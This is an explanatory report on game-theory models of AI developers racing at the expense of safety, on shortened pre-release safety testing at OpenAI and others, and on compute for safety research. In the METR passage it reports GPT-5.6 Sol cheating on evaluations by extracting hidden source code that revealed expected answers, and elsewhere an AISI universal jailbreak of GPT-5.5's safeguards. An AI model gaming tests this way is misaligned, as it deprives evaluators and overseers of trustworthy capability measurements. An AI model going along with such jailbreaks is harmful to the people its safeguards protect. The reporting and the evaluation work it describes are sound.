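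The developers in this model don't calculate an equilibrium. They copy whoever is doing well, so the model predicts which behaviour spreads.

When the prize is close and large, the per-round earnings hardly matter. Suppose unsafe developers are s = 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability p. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, so developers are better off all being safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) is below 1, or p is above about 33%. But one unsafe developer among safe ones takes the whole prize instead of sharing it, so safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%.

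Between 33% and 78%, the developers would be better off acting safely but drift towards acting unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they act safely without regulation. Below 33%, forcing them to act safely makes them worse off. With more developers, the range in which regulation helps gets wider, because at least one of them is more likely to act unsafely and win.

If the prize is far off, developers care more about their earnings in each round, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. In this case, Han and colleagues found conditions under which developers are too careful and a regulator should encourage them to take more risk.

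That advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. The results for a nearby prize also held when all the developers shared the harm, but the analysis leaves out harm to people outside the race. A regulator worried about an AI model that helps strangers make a pathogen would want to intervene at much lower levels of risk.

### How decisive a small lead is

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Two states compete for a military technology, and each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before. State 1 wins with probability

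e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them secret. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart learn that racing is pointless, but states that are close learn that they must cut safety to win. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, though complete ignorance is still at least as safe as secrecy.

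They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A few well-chosen cases like this show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't test it.

The race to sell AI models is probably not very decisive, since several companies a few months apart all have many customers. It would become decisive if the first company to reach some level of ability gained a permanent lead, and people who expect this tend to be the most worried about racing.

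In another version, the loser's safety matters too. That fits AI better, since rival models are in use at the same time and any of them could cause harm. States then choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

### Safety gains spent on performance

All of this suggests that risk should fall if safety measures require fewer resources or work better. But developers may use the gain to increase performance, a possibility modelled by Robert Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and others. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the risk of releasing a model from 10% to 5%. The developer may respond by building a more powerful model with a risk of 8% even with the safeguard, so the risk falls by two percentage points instead of five. If the more powerful model has a risk of 12%, the safeguard has led to a higher risk than before.

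*Racing to the Precipice* cannot produce this result because its model assumes that danger depends only on precautions, not on how capable the AI is, which is a serious omission for frontier AI systems.

How much developers offset a safety gain depends on the shape of the trade-off between safety and performance and on the state of the race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Trager's group found that states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave, which roughly means that the first precautions reduce performance only a little and later ones reduce it more. Stafford's group found that a bigger gap between competitors raises risk if they are bitter rivals and lowers it otherwise.

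### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that split scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or beat people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

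In the model, once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though building AGI has negative expected value for whoever does it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that this happens because a catastrophe hits a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it if all goes well, every company loses 100 if it goes badly, and the chance of its going badly is 20% whoever builds it. The winner's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −20, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects −16. Joining is therefore better, although both companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. Joining remains better even if the extra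 competition raises the risk, as long as the risk stays below about 24%.

In the model, giving each company more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on the same critical number of companies. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because the companies spend some of them on safety. Restricting compute can therefore increase risk when there are few companies and reduce it when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, commitments to go slowly and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. These results don't establish whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number today.

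### Models in which the schedule can move

In the models so far, developers respond to competition by changing how careful they are. Two models from autumn 2026 let them change how fast they go.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, pause or do anything in between at each moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

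What happens depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race.
- If it is above (1 − g) × α, racing flat out forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Pacing means deliberately slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up.
- In between, either can happen.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a danger of 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. This small loss is enough to stop a profit-maximising firm from slowing first.

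Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9 and the level of danger stays the same, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy can make pacing harder, because when firms develop models internally and rivals see them only after a delay, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before anyone responds.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety's share is fixed at 5%, and each lab chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. In the model, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit, the same transition takes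 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would behave that way, so neither figure is a prediction. The model adds the comparison with the common rule, which depends heavily on how quickly labs learn about safety. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety cuts the 75% only to 53.6%. But Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning happens without any dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns, so five times the safety compute produces only about 1.6 times the learning. A reader who thinks extra compute helps safety research more than this would expect a larger benefit.

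*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries in which safety also improves at a fixed rate over time. A country that moves early gives up the safety it would have gained by waiting. A natural extension, according to the paper, would be to let the countries choose how much to invest in safety.

### When cooperation becomes rational

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out general conditions for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A developer has more reason to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too, if it would lose little by being careful when they are not, and if it would gain little by exploiting a careful rival. It also has more reason if everyone gains a lot when all are careful and loses heavily when nobody is.

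These conditions fit into one inequality. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is the better choice when

p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (racing alone) + (1 − p) × (both racing)

where each bracketed phrase stands for the developer's own payoff in that situation. Suppose the payoffs are 8 if both are careful, 2 for being careful alone, 10 for racing alone and 4 if both race. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust will fix it. If a law or an agreement to share profits cuts the payoff from racing alone to 7, being careful becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

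So trust matters only once the incentives have changed enough. Otherwise, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), every company invests less in safety than it would like, and the companies' relative positions stay about the same.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing in part that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The inequality above uses the same p on both sides, but if the developer's choice influences the rival, p should be higher on the left. With the original payoffs, a developer whose restraint raised p from 20% to 80% would expect 6.8 from being careful and 5.2 from racing.

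It is unclear how much one company's restraint slows its competitors. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company credibly commits to going slowly. In Gan's model, they slow down only partially, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

### How people play the game

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a version of the race online in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, and tied players split them. But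 a winner who had played Unsafe had a chance of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, of losing everything.

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. People still often chose Unsafe. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely, but the data supported neither prediction.

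They then looked for other patterns and found that the most robust was players copying their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often overall, but the estimated effect of race position was only just statistically significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect was also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival. These patterns should be tested again on new players, because the researchers found them after their original predictions had failed.

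The game also differs from a real AI race in that a player's setback hurts only that player, and the loser keeps what they have earned. Coming second in a real race would not protect anyone from a catastrophe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The models followed very different strategies, and some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race. Their choices also changed when the researchers presented an identical game in another form. Such simulations are therefore poor evidence of how companies will behave.

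### What is allowed to give in each model

None of these models can say whether safety gives before features or reliability, because the modellers decided in advance what could give.

| Model | What developers choose | What is fixed | What absorbs the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level | Capability | Safety |
| Han and colleagues | Safe or unsafe work in each round | The product | Safety |
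| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety level | Capability | Safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety | Each company's resources | Safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed | Pace of safety research | The safety margin or the schedule |
| Gan | Capability research's share of compute | Safety's share of compute | Service to customers |

In four of the six models, a developer can go faster only by cutting safety. It cannot drop a feature or ship a buggier product. Because these models assume that safety is what developers give up, they predict only how much of it is lost to competition.

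Gan's model comes closest to offering another option, since labs that race harder leave less compute for customers. But customers don't affect the labs' payoffs in the model, so a lab loses nothing by serving them badly, whereas a real company would lose revenue. The model also illustrates that safety can suffer even when no lab cuts safety's share of compute. Racing labs still use 5% of their compute for safety, but they have had less time to learn by the time they reach dangerous levels of ability.

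To predict what gives first, a model would have to let a developer save time in several ways and compare the cost of each. Suppose a company is two weeks late. Dropping a feature would lose $5 million in sales, and shipping known bugs would lose $8 million. Cutting two weeks of safety testing would add a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $20 million. Dropping the feature would therefore be best for society. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, cutting testing costs it $2 million, so it would cut safety testing first. If it expected to pay more than a quarter, it would drop the feature. The choice depends on the share of the damage the company expects to pay, which most of these models either leave out or fix by assumption.

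### When being safe helps a developer win

In all four models where developers cut safety under pressure, safety work makes a developer less likely to win the race. Critics reply that safety and capability are partly complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable. Much of the training that makes an AI model follow instructions, and so makes it easier to sell, also makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want.

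*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Suppose it reduces speed by q units instead, so that the team's score is c − q × s. If no team knows any capability, the equilibrium safety level becomes µ / (q × e × n). For the two teams in the first example, halving q from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1 and eliminates the danger. If safety makes a team faster, so that q is negative, no team has a reason to cut it.

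But q averages very different kinds of work. Competition, like customer pressure, would leave instruction training intact but reduce testing of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Complementarity may therefore make a developer look more careful than it is.

Companies might also compete on safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on a provider's language model. The firms and the provider each choose how much to invest in safety, aiming to maximise profit. Some safety-related costs can grow with sales, so a firm with more customers could have more to gain from preventing problems.

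Customers can reward safety only if they notice which developers are careful. The model by Han and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how often they would have to notice. It is built on the assumption that customers don't use a product in a round when its developer has been caught being unsafe. With the model's usual numbers, and ignoring the final prize and the risk of a setback, a developer facing a safe rival earns 1 per round by being safe and 2.4 by being unsafe without getting caught. Being safe therefore earns more only if unsafe behavior would be caught more than about 58% of the time. Customers might well notice that often when an agent deletes their files, but they are unlikely to when a developer shortens a pathogen test.

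## How release deadlines have shortened safety testing and reporting

Race models assume that developers cut safety work under competitive pressure. The best-known report of a real developer doing so appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had just days to assess OpenAI's latest models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) adds that the eight were employees or outside testers who would normally have expected several months.

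Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but days for o3, which it released in April 2025. Sources cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one of them as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

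Most detailed accounts of rushed testing concern OpenAI, possibly only because its staff talk to reporters more. The shortage of similar accounts about other developers is therefore poor evidence that those developers test for longer.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

Many news sites repeated the Financial Times story, but all relied on the same eight people. The six-month figure also comes from a single, unusual model, GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it about seven months before launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Few established tests existed for such a model, so the testers had to work out what to look for.

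One of the newspaper's sources said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only two months into their work. A one-week test would have missed them. By 2025 testers knew about those dangers and could check for them quickly, but a week might still be too short to discover one that nobody had thought of.

The most specific complaint in the story is that OpenAI apparently didn't run some tests on its newer models at all, which faster, automated testing wouldn't explain. OpenAI had committed to checking whether people could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. This involves fine-tuning, or training the model further on specially prepared data, because a model that does badly at a task may do well afterward. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve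 a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such results for any newer model.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said no standard required fine-tuning tests and that it documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. By Windows Central's account, OpenAI accepted that automation had allowed it to spend less time on testing, so the dispute is mainly about whether the tests got worse.

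At least one outside group, METR, had more than a few days with o3. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, and for three weeks according to METR. Both figures may be right if OpenAI counted working days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR still called this a relatively short time. METR had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, and expected that the models would have performed better if it had put in more effort.

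### One week of tests for GPT-4o

An earlier case at OpenAI has stronger evidence, because a company representative confirmed much of it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, described how the company had tested the model.

OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. The model was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new protocol for catastrophic risks, but three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff felt pressure to rush it. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

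A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough for the tests. He had expected this, and in April he and senior leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team did practice runs and booked evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

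The launch date was fixed, but OpenAI had agreed in advance to give up some capability if the tests went badly. That is much better than having no alternative to launching, although it only works if a week of testing is long enough to find the problem. To meet the date, OpenAI shortened testing and held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the voice feature had been delayed until the autumn because of safety tests.

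OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, about six weeks before outside red teamers finished testing it. More than 100 of them worked on the model from early March to late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Some of the testing after the launch may have covered features that OpenAI had not yet released, since the final phase used the full iPhone app.

The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they objected to the process, not to a known danger. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The alleged warnings were about flattery and psychological manipulation, not the catastrophic risks that the one-week tests covered.

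### How long outside evaluators get

Developers seldom publish how long their own staff spent on testing, but they sometimes disclose how long outside testers had. The figures below come from miclchen's list, which an AI model researched and a person spot-checked, so some entries may be wrong. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
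|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | At most 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
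| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These times are all short, but they don't fall steadily. The shortest is for a model from Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. The list includes only models whose developers or evaluators disclosed a duration, so it may not represent the industry.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that comes close. METR received access four weeks before release, and the dates on miclchen's list, 10 July to 7 August 2025, span exactly 20 business days, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the suggested minimum.

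*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators can do in three weeks or less. They can find obvious problems with existing tests and basic prompting, but they usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model, or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability and less sure of their conclusions when they find nothing. Charnock and colleagues base this on published evaluations and discussions with experts, and they report no direct comparison of a short and a long evaluation of the same model.

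Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic had also described AISI's and Apollo's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

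The access times don't prove that a launch date was the cause, since longer evaluations also take up the developer's staff time and outside groups have limited staff. But Charnock and colleagues list meeting release deadlines among the main benefits of short evaluations for developers, and delayed releases among the main drawbacks of long ones.

### Testing a version that isn't final

A developer with a fixed launch date can give outside evaluators more time by letting them start on an earlier version of the model, but the model may change before release. Charnock and colleagues raise this as a problem even with the 20-day standard. If training ends a week before launch, evaluators can get 20 days only by starting on a version that isn't final.

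Developers often give outside evaluators an earlier version of a model to test instead of the final one. METR tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-4.5, AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. In the Financial Times story, a former technical employee of OpenAI called testing checkpoints bad practice, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true of a given checkpoint, but an outsider can't confirm it without testing both the checkpoint and the final model.

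In June 2026, OpenAI gave outside evaluators the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) still could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

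METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based this partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Extra days would have helped only if METR could have used them to build tests that were harder to cheat. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

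### Fixes that nobody outside could check

A developer that cuts tests may never learn about a danger, while one that cuts the time for fixes may release a model before anyone knows whether the fix for a known danger worked.

In April 2026, experts at AISI spent six hours attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration issue.

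OpenAI released the model anyway. It said its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, though it accepted that the new safeguards might be perfectly good.

The recorded reason for the missing check is technical, and neither account mentions a deadline. But OpenAI could have corrected the configuration and waited for AISI to repeat its attack. The first attack took six hours, so a second might not have taken long, though arranging it could have. OpenAI launched without the repeat test, so it evidently didn't require AISI's confirmation before release.

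### Late reports and later corrections

When a developer publishes test results late, outsiders can't point out a missing or badly designed test until people are already relying on the model. If the developer tested the model properly, the delay doesn't make it more dangerous.

OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in May 2024 and published the *GPT‑4o System Card* on 8 August, about twelve weeks later. The report was late partly because the company launched the model before testing was over. Outside red teaming continued until late June, so OpenAI could not have published a complete account in May.

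OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, the same day it released the model. Six days later it revised the alignment section to explain more clearly how the tests related to the model's training, and added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected the scores on a set of health questions because of a configuration error in the earlier tests.

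OpenAI dated and explained these changes, but anyone who used the card in its first week to judge how far to trust the model did so without some important qualifications. A company can meet a publication deadline by leaving some of the checking until later. It isn't clear from the change log whether OpenAI did this, and any document of that length is likely to need some corrections.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

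When the Financial Times story was published, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken the law came a month later.

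OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, while trying to regain its lead in AI coding. It rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

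OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process without showing that ability. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute measures and expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

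If OpenAI's reading is right, it skipped nothing. But it clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model, when it had an obvious interest in the narrower reading. A developer could avoid this suspicion by settling such questions before it knows which model they will affect. This case is weaker evidence about deadlines than the GPT-4o case, because no insider has said that a launch date determined what OpenAI did.

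### Telling efficiency from a shortcut

OpenAI's argument about automation is partly convincing, because its software can check more transcripts in a few weeks than any team of people could read. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the final reply, and used software to label the results. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

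Running a large number of tests matters most for finding rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. If staff check 500 tasks by hand, they have about a 5% chance of seeing it. With 54,000 automated tasks, the chance is over 99%, provided the tasks resemble real use and the software recognises the behaviour.

Running more tests doesn't help if they are all the wrong kind. A developer can run any number of ordinary coding tasks without learning whether a fine-tuned model can help someone make a pathogen. Coverage is therefore the first thing to compare between a long evaluation and a short one. If the short one includes every kind of test in the long one, at equal difficulty, the developer has probably become more efficient. OpenAI reportedly failed to fine-tune its newer models for biological tests, which is evidence against that explanation in its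 case.

Automated tests also need some independence from the people who trained the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used other AI models to write attacks, and half of the attacks in one set of tests came from an attacker that it had not used in training. This helps catch a model that has only learned to resist familiar attacks. Still, OpenAI built both attackers, and the experts at AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Outside groups also tested GPT-6 Astra. One of them, the security company Irregular, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

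The depth of testing is harder to judge from outside. Software can produce a score overnight, but someone then has to work out what it means. When OpenAI looked into an odd result for GPT-5.5, it traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. The incorrect health scores for GPT-6 Astra also show why results need study, since a badly configured test produces scores as quickly as a good one. A developer that automates its tests but cuts the time for studying the results may lose much of the benefit of automation.

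The time left for fixes may be the most revealing measure. If automation really saves two weeks, the developer can use some of that time to fix what the tests find and test again. When testing ends the day before launch, a company that finds a serious problem must choose between a public delay and releasing a model with a known danger, and the testers know this. OpenAI partly solved this problem for GPT-4o by having another version ready to release as a fallback.

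Developers can also ease pressure on the final weeks before a release by testing at other times. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally, and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. According to OpenAI, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later attacked the released system. The assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was not tied to a launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed four-week period.

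Such assessments remove the reason to hurry and cover models that the public may not see for months, but they can't replace a check of the final product.

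## How safety work competes for compute

Safety tests and research into keeping future models under control need chips as well as time. A developer could use the same chips to train a better model or serve more customers. Developers have to commit to their chip supply long in advance, so giving one team more chips this month usually means taking them from another.

### Where the chips go

Developers use their compute mainly for research and development (R&D) and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

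Most R&D compute doesn't go into training the models that people use. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D compute spending, though these estimates have wide margins of error.

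Safety work uses both R&D and inference compute. Alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities come out of the R&D budget, while the filters on a public model run alongside inference. Epoch AI's breakdowns don't list safety separately, and developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to estimate its share.

### Why safety research can always wait

Inference pays for itself quickly. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic earned about $4.5 billion from its $2.7 billion of inference compute, or $1.67 for every dollar spent. At $2.25 an hour, the middle of the price range that Denain and Wu assume, 1,000 chips cost about $5 million for three months. If customers are waiting, those chips could bring in about $8 million. A safety team that wants the chips has to persuade the company that its experiment is worth more than that revenue, but the team can seldom put a figure on the benefit.

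This comparison uses an average, and the next customer may be worth less than the last. When no customers are waiting, lending idle chips to a safety team costs the company almost nothing. But capability researchers will usually want them too. Their experiments don't earn money immediately either, but the researchers can point to higher test scores and a better next product. Research on controlling future models may not be useful for years, and much of the benefit goes to other companies and the public.

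Safety work is also easier to postpone. A developer can't stop serving its customers for a month, and interrupting a large training run is expensive. But it can repeatedly put off a safety experiment until the next quarter without anyone outside noticing.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to reserve compute for safety research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, so that this work would not have to compete for it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. A team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, had those four years to solve the problem. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

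Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen anonymous sources told him that the team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

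Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

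*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

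OpenAI also disputed what it had promised. In 2024 senators wrote to ask whether it would honour the commitment (U.S. Senate, 2024). NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would, and that Altman described the 20% as for "safety efforts across the entire company". In the original announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman's description. But OpenAI also described this work as additional to making current models such as ChatGPT safer, so ordinary product safety shouldn't count towards the 20%.

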